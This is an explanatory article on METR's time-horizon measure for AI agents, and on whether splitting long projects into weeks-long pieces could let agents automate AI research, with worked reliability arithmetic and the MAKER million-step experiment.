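# Whether AI systems that can do multi-week tasks could split up long projects and so automate AI research

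## What a time horizon measures and what automating AI research means

AI research is the research and engineering that makes AI systems better. The idea that machines might take it over is about as old as the field. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the early computer scientist I. J. Good, who predicted in 1964 that the first machine smarter than a person would bring on an "intelligence explosion". To forecast when AI systems could do this work, many forecasters now use a measure called the time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which the system is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%.

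Time horizons now run to days, while research projects can take months or years. An AI system that can reliably finish tasks lasting a few weeks might carry out a much longer project if someone can split the project into pieces that size. Whether that works for AI research depends partly on what a time horizon measures and what the research consists of.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, introduced the time-horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). The original set had 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four file names belongs to a shell script, take a person about a second. One task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format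 to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. METR (2026) later enlarged the set to 228 tasks, of which 31 take eight hours or longer.

METR first times professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average and are paid to attempt the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, an average that keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. METR estimates the length when it has no reliable timing, which is more common for long tasks.

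Next, METR gives the same tasks to agents. An agent is an AI model that works through many steps with tools, such as a code editor, without a person directing each step. The scaffold is the program around the model that supplies the tools and keeps the work going. METR runs each agent several times on each task and marks each run as a success or failure. For tasks with a graded score, the pass mark is a level that human experts reached.

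Agents do well on short tasks and worse on long ones, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve, a logistic curve, to each agent's results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here *p* is the predicted chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Equivalently, the odds of success equal (*h*/*t*) raised to the power *β*. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are even, so the chance of success is 50%.

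Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and a *β* of 0.86. On a task that takes a person 24 minutes, *h*/*t* is 5, so the odds of success are 5 to the power 0.86, or about four to one. That is an 80% chance, so the agent's 80% horizon is 24 minutes.

| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 64% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 36% |
| 10 hours | 20% |

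The gap in this example is typical. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Both figures come from the same two-parameter curve, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. One of the paper's main authors pointed this out in a later note for METR, and added that measuring a 99% horizon would need around 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. No such set existed, which is a problem for anyone who wants to chain many tasks together and needs each to succeed. A 50% horizon also does not mean that the agent has an even chance on each task of that length.

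In November 2026 the best models had a 50% time horizon of about one working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article on METR's latest update.

### What the number does not mean

The week in a one-week horizon is the time a human expert would need for the task, not the time the agent spends on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes its measurements.

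The expert is also new to the job. METR's tasks are self-contained, and the people it times know nothing about them beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or freelance contractor two hours. Somebody who already knows the project would need much less time. On a small set of repairs to METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and that the agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. If the same ratio held for longer work, a 40-hour horizon would correspond to about two to eight hours of work by an experienced insider, which is what researchers at AI companies are.

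METR also chooses tasks with clear instructions and a result that a program can score, and most jobs are messier than that. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for "messiness", counting features such as a changing environment. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but were improving about as fast on both. In follow-up work, METR found that performance also drops substantially when the work is judged as a whole instead of scored automatically. The horizon can also be quite different outside software. According to the note for METR, it is 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an AI system to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

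Even within software the estimates are rough, and they became rougher as models became too capable for the tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, a researcher at METR, put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR also leaves failed attempts out of its human timings, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking them into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of that analysis. So the rate of progress is better established than any one model's horizon, and the method has not been precise enough to distinguish a model that can do one week's work from one that can do three.

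Task length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 26 AI systems without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Difficulty for the AI systems barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. So the step from one week to ten weeks may not resemble earlier tenfold steps.

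In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview, Filan raised an objection to measuring tasks by how long they take people. Solving a certain kind of differential equation, he said, takes a trained person about as long as multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand, though the equation is plainly harder. Rein, one of the researchers behind the measure, replied that METR wants to factor out expertise. AI models could already solve Olympiad mathematics problems but still struggled with ordinary errands. With expertise set aside, length reflects something like the number of actions a task requires, and long projects differ from short ones in that number.

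### What counts as one task

METR's tasks are meant to be coherent units of work that nobody can trivially split into independent pieces. Without this rule, task length would be meaningless, because one could combine a thousand one-hour mathematics problems and call the result a thousand-hour task. METR regards those problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. It treats a search through ten million words for a few scattered facts the same way, since many people, or many copies of a model, could each search part of the text. METR's standard example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

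The rule is sensible, but it also makes decomposition a problem for the measure. Decomposition means splitting a project into pieces that separate workers can do and whose results can be joined. A project might take one engineer six months. If it splits easily into 26 independent pieces of a week each, then under METR's rule it is a one-week task done 26 times, and an agent with a one-week horizon has some chance of completing it. If each week's work depends on what the engineer learned in earlier weeks, it is a six-month task, far beyond what the agent can do. The agent's measured horizon is the same in both cases, so judging what it can do with the project also requires knowing how the project splits.

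Many real projects are harder to classify than either example because people can split them, but only with effort. Someone must decide where to divide the project, write down what each worker needs to know, and fix whatever doesn't fit when the results are combined. METR's rule doesn't determine whether such a project counts as one long task or many short ones. The classification may also change, since a project that looks indivisible on the first day can become a list of short jobs once somebody has written a good plan.

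Longer time horizons are harder to interpret. Most work that takes people months involves collaboration, according to the note for METR, and METR's tasks involve none. A three-year horizon could mean that the AI system can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the person's whole job unaided. According to the note, there is no right answer, because METR had no tasks in which an agent goes back and forth with a person.

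### The parts of AI research

AI research involves several kinds of work, some easier to split into smaller tasks than others. Researchers propose ideas, such as a new way of training a model to correct its own mistakes, and decide which to try first. They write code for the new method and for the large body of software that runs training and testing. They then run experiments, training small models with and without the change and comparing them. Promising changes go into a large training run, which occupies many chips for a long time and is expensive to repeat. At every stage, researchers interpret the results to judge whether an improvement is real, whether it will hold at a larger scale, and what to try next.

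METR's tasks cover some of this. In the interview with Filan, Rein gives the example of a hard task: repairing a neural network after someone has scrambled its embeddings, the lists of numbers by which the network represents words. This takes a machine-learning engineer about eight hours and requires experiments as well as code. But the question is supplied and the result is scored. It is an easy-to-check task, one whose result an agent can test quickly and automatically, so that it can find and fix its own mistakes. Choosing the question takes research judgment, the ability to pick good questions, experiments and interpretations when no quick test shows which is right.

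AI research depends on computing power as well as labour of either kind. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) describes a model's capability as the product of its training compute and "compute multipliers", meaning better methods that get more out of the same computing power. Researchers need computing power to run the experiments that lead to these multipliers. In Cotra's simple economic model, labour and experiments matter about equally, and the pace of discovery rises with the square root of each. Without more chips, a company would need four times the effective labour to double that pace and nine times to triple it. Even if AI systems did all of its researchers' work, they could still have to wait for experiments to finish.

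### Automated coding, parity and full automation

Forecasts about "automating AI research" can refer to different events. The narrowest is automated coding. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, part of a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, defines it in terms of a "superhuman coder". A company could use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many copies of this system as it has human research engineers, and each copy would finish coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. These tasks include programming an experiment, but not coming up with the idea for it or deciding whether it should come first.

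Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, places AI research parity at the first moment when removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing all the humans. For example, a company at parity would lose more progress by going back to the AI of 2020 than by dismissing all its human researchers. The two losses need not add up to 100%, because people and machines depend on each other. In Cotra's example of farming, yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machines and by 100% without people, so agriculture has not yet reached parity.

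Full automation of AI research goes further than parity. AI systems do all the ideation and implementation, and removing the humans would barely slow progress. Cotra sets the threshold at a slowdown of less than 25% if the leading company dismissed its entire technical staff, and calls the figure arbitrary. A company that would slow by 90% without its AI systems and by 70% without its researchers has passed parity but is far from full automation. It may well still need people to choose ideas and interpret results.

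A time horizon measured on easy-to-check software tasks is most relevant to automated coding. It is weaker evidence about parity, which depends on how much of a company's progress comes from such work, and weaker still about full automation, which requires research judgment. The AI 2027 forecast expected the first superhuman coder to have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a leading AI company, but did not include this in the definition. A system could therefore meet every condition for automated coding and still need people to tell it what to build.

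## The argument that long projects are many shorter ones

People usually find long projects easier to divide than short ones. In March 2026 Cotra used this observation to argue that AI agents may not need a time horizon of months or years to carry out long projects. If most of these projects are collections of shorter tasks, a horizon of about two working weeks might be enough.

The argument came out of a forecast that proved too cautious. In January, Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. Seven weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 could at least sometimes solve 14 of the 19 tasks in METR's set that take people more than eight hours, and it could solve four of them reliably. Cotra raised her guess to more than 100 hours. She also wondered whether the concept of a time horizon still works for tasks that take people several weeks.

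### From one hour to several years

Cotra compares tasks of different lengths. A typical one-hour task is finding out why a single test of a program fails. Having one person read the error message and another change the line of code wouldn't help, because each action depends on everything that came before it. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, has recognisable parts, but whoever writes the rules of the game finds that they depend on how the graphics work. One person working for a day would probably finish it fastest.

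Once a project takes a month of work, dividing it becomes useful. For an online shop, once somebody has written down how the parts fit together, one person can build the checkout while another builds the page for managing stock. Even someone working alone may benefit from breaking the project into a list of smaller jobs. When a project takes years of labour, people nearly always divide it into milestones and share it among a team.

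Very few tasks seem to be year-long tasks in the way fixing a bug is an hour-long task. Cotra suspects that most software projects that take many person-months are bundles of tasks of a few weeks each, much as a long school test is a bundle of short questions. A possible exception is struggling with a hard mathematical conjecture for a year before making a breakthrough.

In the strongest version of the argument, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on projects of any size. Manager agents would divide the current goal into pieces, and other agents would each do one piece. All of them would keep records good enough that no single agent had to understand the whole project. Each manager's job would also be limited in length, so a bigger project would need more agents and perhaps more layers of managers, but not agents that can do longer tasks.

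Cotra thinks splitting up long projects this way probably won't fully work. Even teams that track their goals in detail benefit a lot from members who have an intuitive sense of the bigger picture. Splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for people without that sense to carry it out might take two months. But she thinks the approach could work for a surprisingly large class of software projects. Agents are cheaper and more patient than people, so they could do far more documentation and tracking than a human team would.

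Cotra gave a 10% probability that AI systems would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. She had given the same figure in January, and other forecasters had told her it seemed a bit high, but by March it seemed about right to her again. The argument about splitting projects mainly concerns software engineering, and she thought that predicting even full automation of software engineering required an aggressive reading of the evidence. AI research also needs research judgment and creativity, at which AI systems still seemed worse than people. She thought full automation was much more likely within three to five years than within the year. By November she had concluded that AI had probably already at least doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, but Anthropic still had its human researchers.

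### How much waiting the argument would save

The argument matters for forecasts because long horizons take many doublings to reach. Suppose the current horizon is 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, the rate that Faisal reports from METR's November 2026 update. The number of months until the horizon reaches *H* hours is then

$$3.6 \times \log_2(H/40)$$

The table below shows the waits, assuming 2,000 working hours in a year. The last column uses the slower rate of one doubling every 196 days, which METR found over a longer period starting with GPT-2.

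| Length of project | Hours | Doublings from 40 hours | Wait at 3.6 months per doubling | Wait at 196 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two working weeks | 80 | 1 | 3.6 months | 6 months |
| One person-year | 2,000 | 5.6 | 20 months | 36 months |
| 100 person-years | 200,000 | 12.3 | 44 months | 79 months |

If a single agent's horizon has to cover the whole project, then at the faster rate agents are 44 months away from being able to do a research programme of 100 person-years. Cotra argues that agents that can do 80-hour tasks could do such a programme by dividing it up, which would make it possible more than three years sooner.

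The first wait is also the most sensitive to measurement error. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error in the human timings, as large as the typical difference between two people, would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The true horizon behind a measured 40 hours could then be 92 hours, in which case agents have already passed the 80-hour mark, or 17 hours, which would put that mark about eight months away.

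A 50% horizon is also a weaker standard than what Cotra means by "consistently". Because 80% horizons are typically four to six times shorter, an agent that succeeds at 80-hour tasks 80% of the time would need a 50% horizon of about 320 to 480 hours. Starting from 40 hours, reaching that would take 11 to 13 months at the faster rate, which is much longer than 3.6 months but far less than 44.

### Solo time and team time

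METR measures tasks by solo time, the time one person needs working alone. Cotra reports that her METR colleague Tom (evidently Tom Cunningham) proposed that team time, the calendar time a large team needs for the same project, might be a better measure of a task's intrinsic difficulty.

For the tasks METR had used until then, which took people between a second and about 20 hours, the two measures are very similar, because adding people would hardly speed up the work. For longer projects, they can differ greatly. Two projects might each take one engineer a year, but a team could finish one in six weeks and need most of a year for the other. If Cunningham's conjecture is right, the project that takes the team longer is much harder for AI.

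The conjecture implies that solo-time horizons should start to grow faster than exponentially, even if AI systems keep improving at the same rate. Suppose, for example, that solo time and team time are equal up to 40 hours. Beyond that, each doubling of solo time adds only 20 hours to team time, because most of the extra work can go to extra people. Suppose also that the longest project AI can handle, measured in team time, doubles every 3.6 months.

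| Months from the start | Team-time horizon | Solo-time horizon | Solo-time horizon if it only kept doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 3.6 | 80 hours | 160 hours | 80 hours |
| 7.2 | 160 hours | 2,560 hours | 160 hours |
| 10.8 | 320 hours | 655,360 hours | 320 hours |

In this example, the solo-time horizon doubles twice in the first period, four times in the second and eight times in the third. It passes 300 person-years within eleven months. The last row greatly overestimates human teams, since it assumes that at least 2,000 people could work together for eight weeks without wasting any effort. If extra people help less than this, the solo-time horizon rises more slowly.

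One reader of METR's original paper described a similar effect in chess. If somebody had measured chess programs by how long a grandmaster must think about each move to beat them, the number would have risen steadily until shortly after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. It would then have become infinite, because no amount of thinking was enough. A direct measure of how well the programs played would not have jumped. A sudden rise in solo-time horizons could likewise come from the choice of measure, without a sudden change in the AI systems.

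Cotra thought in March that the faster growth should begin "about now". Horizons have since been doubling roughly twice as fast as in METR's long-run trend, but this is weak evidence for the conjecture because much of the acceleration dates from 2024 and 2025, when horizons were still shorter than a working day and solo time and team time were almost the same. Fithian looked for the predicted pattern in METR's larger set of tasks and did not find it. Above half an hour, each doubling of human time raised the difficulty for AI systems by nearly the same amount. If long tasks were becoming relatively easier, these increases should shrink for the longest tasks. However, the set has few tasks longer than a working day, so the beginning of such a change could easily fail to show up in the data.

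The conjecture fits better with forecasts for one kind of software work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) predicts that by the end of 2026 AI systems will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on fairly difficult software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Cotra had already put the horizon above 100 hours for extremely well-specified software tasks. Such work may be easy for AI because it splits well. It may also be easy because an agent can test its result and keep repairing it, which would help even if one agent did everything in sequence. The long horizons alone are consistent with either explanation.

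Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's original paper, warned in his note for METR that speculating about horizons of months or years is "fraught". METR's tasks come from a loosely defined range of work, which could reasonably be extended to longer projects in several ways, and each could produce a quite different trend. For example, an AI system could have a horizon of decades on large programs with precise specifications but only weeks on research of the kind one person pursues for a year.

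METR bases a task's length only on successful attempts, which can also be misleading for very long tasks. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than three centuries. METR's rule would count this as a seven-year task, although most mathematicians could not have done it in a lifetime. Measuring team time does not clearly fix this, because nobody knows how long a large team would have taken.

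### Earlier forms of the argument

Cotra had used "horizon" differently in her 2020 report on when AI might transform the economy, where it described training. A task has a long horizon if a model must do a lot of work before anyone can tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. Predicting the next word gives feedback almost at once, while a research project may give none for months. Training on long-horizon tasks therefore takes far more computing power, and if AI research required such training, automating it would be much more expensive.

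Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the work on AI 2027, thought developers could avoid this much computation. He expected them to train AI systems mostly on shorter tasks, then a little on longer ones. He estimated that transformative AI would take around 10<sup>29</sup> operations with 2020 methods, and thought Cotra's view implied something like 10<sup>36</sup>, ten million times as much. Decomposition offers another way to reduce the computation, because if agents can do a year's work as a series of two-week pieces, developers may never have to train them on a year-long task.

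Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, explicitly claimed that long projects break down into shorter ones. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), he proposed a scale for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A "t-AGI" is a system that beats most human experts on most intellectual tasks when the experts have time *t* to do them. For example, a 1-minute AGI can answer questions about a short passage of text, a 1-day AGI can write an insightful essay or review a scientific paper, and a 1-month AGI can supervise large projects and make new scientific discoveries.

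Ngo's scale effectively ends at one year. He wrote that a 1-year AGI would beat people at nearly everything, because longer projects almost always break down into subtasks that don't require knowledge of the whole. He gave the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example of such a project, which is close to the kind of work that Cotra later considered a possible exception. Ngo's threshold of a year of work is also 25 times as long as Cotra's 80 hours, a gap that would take nearly 17 months to close at the current rate of doubling.

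Ngo also extended the scale to teams. A "(t,n)-AGI" beats any group of *n* people working together for time *t*, and he pictured superintelligence as a system that beats all eight billion people working together for a year. The extended scale keeps the number of workers separate from calendar time, whereas a solo-time horizon converts both into one person's hours.

Kokotajlo gave his best-known version of the argument in March 2025, in a discussion of METR's first results. He asked people to imagine AI systems that do ten-year tasks with almost perfect reliability but cannot do 160-year tasks. On a steady exponential trend, reaching 160-year tasks would take four more doublings, or more than two years at the rate METR had measured. Kokotajlo found this implausible. He reasoned that a system that can do tasks only up to a certain length must lack some skill that longer tasks require. It is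 hard to think of many skills that a 160-year project requires and a ten-year project does not.

Kokotajlo's argument does not depend on splitting the project, because an agent with the right skills might work on one indivisible problem for as long as necessary. Cotra's argument could hold even if every agent lost track of the project after two weeks, provided that other agents could take over. Evidence that agents can work alone for a long time would therefore support Kokotajlo's argument without showing that projects split well.

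Other participants objected that skills are rarely all or nothing. An agent's planning might improve gradually, and its horizon would then grow gradually too. Kokotajlo agreed that skills usually improve by degrees but thought that this only complicated the argument. An AI system that equals people at every task must, by definition, equal them at tasks of any length. But he conceded that METR's horizon, which measures whether the system succeeds at all, could keep growing forever without becoming infinite. He became less confident in the argument from definitions but was still interested in the intuition that going from one hour to ten hours is harder than going from one year to ten years.

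### What has to be true

Cotra's argument becomes easier to test as a list of premises:

1. Agents reliably complete pieces of a certain length, such as 80 hours.
2. Agents can find a way to split a long project into pieces of that length.
3. Handovers lose little of what the next worker needs.
4. Agents can check the finished pieces and join them into a working whole.
5. AI research is work for which all of this holds.

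Together these premises imply that agents could carry out AI research projects of any length without a longer time horizon. METR's measurements mainly concern how reliably agents complete single pieces, and they don't show that agents are reliable enough even for those. Writing for METR, Kwa warned that some tasks are worth giving to an AI system only if its success rate is above 98%, especially when errors are hard to detect. An agent with a 50% horizon of 80 hours would complete only about half of 80-hour pieces.

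The work of splitting up a project could limit the argument even if every piece is easy. A six-month project is about 1,000 hours of work, and Cotra's two months of planning would be about 330. An agent with a reliable 80-hour horizon could do all the pieces but not write the plan. Other agents might split the planning as well. If planning always takes a third as long as the work it covers, planning those 330 hours would take 110, and planning those 110 would take about 37, which is within the 80-hour horizon.

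But planning may require somebody to understand the whole project. If planning can't be split and always takes a third of the project's length, an agent with an 80-hour horizon can manage projects of only 240 hours. Splitting would then triple the length of project that agents can do, a gain that takes less than six months at the current rate of progress. Agents could do projects of unlimited length only if planning also splits well or takes a shrinking share of the work as projects grow.

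In a handover, a worker takes over unfinished work knowing only what somebody has written down. One person who replied to Ngo gave an example of what such records can miss. He had helped design a new type of lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. After a month or two of thinking about it, he could immediately list the consequences of using a less powerful laser, even if nobody had asked him that before. Ngo answered that his framework already treats a month of original lidar research as a task for a 1-month AGI. That is a fair defence of his scale, but it makes the 80-hour threshold look too low for research in which most of the month goes into building an understanding.

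Even when everything important is written down, newcomers need time to absorb it, as the contractors who repaired METR's code did. A project that gives every piece to a new agent could face a similar delay with each one. Agents are cheap and quick enough that this may be acceptable, as long as the records contain what they need.

Checking is easiest when the pieces have clear tests. For the online shop, a program can test whether the checkout and the stock page work and whether a sale reduces the stock. Larger projects can have faults in the overall design that only appear after many pieces have passed their own tests. Kwa expects the remaining failures to become more complicated as horizons grow, so that people spend longer on each one. An AI system that needs help half as often may therefore save less than half of the human work.

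AI research includes many pieces that fit this pattern, such as building the software for an experiment or running a fixed series of comparisons. But the results often change the plan. Suppose a company asks thousands of agents to find a training method that learns from less data. Nobody can list all the pieces at the start, because the second month's experiments depend on the first month's results. A manager agent could write a new plan every two weeks, which would keep each planning job short. Each time, though, it would have to decide which results to believe and which ideas to abandon, often long before any test could show whether it had chosen well.

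## A puzzle of a million steps and the arithmetic of chained pieces

Small risks grow quickly when a project depends on many pieces. A system that gets 99% of its steps right makes its first mistake after about 100 steps on average, so it has almost no chance of getting a million right in a row. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) got round this for one puzzle with MAKER, a system that made more than a million moves without an error, using a small, cheap model.

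### The Towers of Hanoi, one move at a time

The Towers of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2<sup>*D*</sup> − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. In earlier research, models asked for the whole solution at once usually managed five or six disks (at most 63 moves) and failed beyond that.

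MAKER uses a new call to the model for each move. The call receives a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returns the next move and the new position, which MAKER passes to the next call. MAKER repeats the call for each move several times and accepts an answer once it has *k* more votes than any other. It discards any response that has the wrong format or exceeds 750 tokens (word fragments), because an overlong response is often a sign that the model's reasoning has gone wrong.

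Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, and that all the wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case. The right move then wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

On short responses the model, GPT-4.1 mini, made about one error in a thousand. With *p* at 99.9%, the formula gives these chances for the 20-disk puzzle:

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance of accepting a wrong move | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
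|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 1,000 | less than 1 in 10<sup>455</sup> |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes. Most moves needed only three votes, although one took 18 rounds. Each extra vote required makes errors about a thousand times rarer, so a 30-disk puzzle, which takes over a billion moves, would need a lead of only four. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps *s*, and the total computation grows in proportion to *s* ln *s*. Going from a million steps to a billion therefore takes about 1,500 times as much computation.

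### Why the voting worked

Voting helps only if the model's errors are mostly independent. If the model makes the same mistake every time, the mistake wins the vote. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on a sample of 10,000 steps and found no step that it got wrong both times. Errors were less independent among the long and badly formatted responses. When they tried to repair such responses instead of discarding them, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than chance would explain.

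The steps were also tiny, so correct answers matched exactly and were easy to count. Voting becomes very expensive with larger steps, because two samples agree only if they agree on every move. By the paper's formula, giving each call 1,000 moves instead of one would multiply the cost by 2.7 at the same voting lead, and 10,000 moves would multiply it by about 22,000. Two engineers who each spend a week on the same feature will never write identical code, so pieces of the size Cotra has in mind need a way to test the result, or at least to judge whether two different versions do the same thing.

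MAKER also didn't have to work out how to split the puzzle, because the researchers supplied the strategy and defined a step as one move. Kar and Kumar (2025), in *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving for Robust Long Horizon Tasks*, object that real workflows have irregular boundaries that somebody must first discover, and that MAKER gets its reliability from brute-force sampling. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only execution, which means following a plan, and not insight, which means coming up with one. They did try a version in which agents also propose and vote on ways to split a problem, and report promising results on multiplying large numbers, a much simpler job than planning a research project.

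The puzzle also makes handovers unusually easy. The next worker needs to know only the position of the disks and the last move, whereas people who take over each other's projects usually lose some information. MAKER is strong evidence that a chain of AI calls can be extremely long if something catches the errors at every step, but it is almost no evidence that agents can work out what the steps should be.

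### A project of fifty pieces

Suppose a project consists of fifty 80-hour pieces, about two years of work for one person, and a mistake in any piece ruins the result. If each piece is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole project is correct with probability *p*<sup>50</sup>. That is about 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> when *p* is 50%, about 0.5% when *p* is 90%, and about 60% when *p* is 99%.

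Agents can do much better if they can try again. Suppose a checker accepts every correct piece but also lets through a share *m* of the failed ones, and agents repeat each piece until the checker accepts it. An attempt produces a correct, accepted piece with probability *p* and a faulty, accepted piece with probability (1 − *p*)*m*. An accepted piece is therefore right with probability

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)m}$$

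| Worker's success rate | Failures the checker misses | Accepted pieces that are right | Whole project right | Attempts per piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 90.9% | 0.9% | 1.8 |
| 80% | 10% | 97.6% | 29% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1% | 99.0% | 61% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 99.1% | 64% | 9.9 |

If a worker succeeds half the time on each piece and the checker misses 10% of failures, the project has less than a 1% chance of success. If the checker misses only 1%, that chance rises to 61%. Reaching 61% with the checker that misses 10% would require raising the worker's success rate from 50% to 91%. A worker that fails nine times out of ten can still finish the project if the checker is good enough, though it needs about ten attempts per piece.

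The checker matters more than the worker because retries can make up for failed attempts, but not for faults that nobody notices. A miss rate of 1% may be hard to reach, especially if agents write their own tests and build the same misunderstanding into both the test and the work. But the example is harsher than many real projects, where somebody can find and repair a faulty piece later.

### When trying again doesn't help

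The formula assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success, which isn't true of real tasks. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about two hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always solved about a third of these tasks, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. So although its overall success rate was about 50%, retrying didn't help on many of the tasks it failed.

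The same pattern appears across METR's larger set. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen compared each AI system's repeated runs on each task. In 83% of cases, all the runs had the same outcome. The figure would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent and the chance of success had depended only on the system and the task's length.

If a third of all pieces are beyond the agent, the chance that a project of fifty pieces contains none of them is (2/3)<sup>50</sup>, or about one in 600 million. A perfect checker would not help, because the agent would never produce a correct version of an impossible piece. An imperfect checker makes matters worse, because it will eventually accept a wrong version if the agent keeps trying. If it misses 1% of failures, this will take 100 attempts on average.

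A limit on attempts would avoid some of this. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a piece on each attempt would fail ten times in a row only about one time in a thousand, so ten rejections are good evidence that it can't do the piece. A manager agent could then split the piece again, or give it to a different model or a person. This works only if smaller pieces are easier and the difficulty doesn't come from the plan itself.

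METR's thirds describe a model from August 2025 on tasks that take a couple of hours. The proportions could differ for newer models on week-long tasks.

### Do agents have a half-life?

The same arithmetic may explain why agents fail more often on longer tasks in the first place. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, measured by the time a person would need. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying substance, and its 50% horizon is its half-life:

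$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

Here *S*(*t*) is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, and *T*<sub>50</sub> is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

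An agent with a 40-hour half-life would have a 99% horizon of 35 minutes. To complete 80-hour pieces 99% of the time, an agent would need a half-life of about 5,500 hours. A half-life that started at 40 hours and doubled every 3.6 months would reach that level in just over two years.

If Ord's model is right, splitting a task doesn't by itself improve the chance of success, because fifty 80-hour pieces carry the same total risk of failure as one 4,000-hour task. Checking between pieces and repeating the ones that failed does improve it, and this is also how MAKER got through its million moves.

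Ord found that his curve fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model in the data, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes. The ratio of 0.25 is within the margin of error of the 0.32 that a constant failure rate predicts. People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. They succeeded on about half of tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant rate would give them about 6% at 12 hours, but they managed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but noted that the data combined people of different abilities, which could produce the same effect.

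In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord withdrew the constant rate in February 2026. A reanalysis of METR's data had added a second number, *k*, that lets the failure rate change during a task:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}$$

When *k* is 1, the rate is constant, and when it is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. The estimate was below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. For an agent with a 40-hour horizon, the change has large effects in both directions:

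| | Constant rate (*k* = 1) | Falling rate (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Success on an 80-hour task | 25% | 35% |
| Success on a 400-hour task | 0.1% | 6% |

The falling rate improves the prospects of one agent attempting a very long task, but worsens those of a chain of pieces that must nearly all succeed. With the falling rate, reaching a 99% success rate on 80-hour pieces would take about 40 months instead of 26. None of these figures is secure, because METR's curve fits the data slightly better than this one and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

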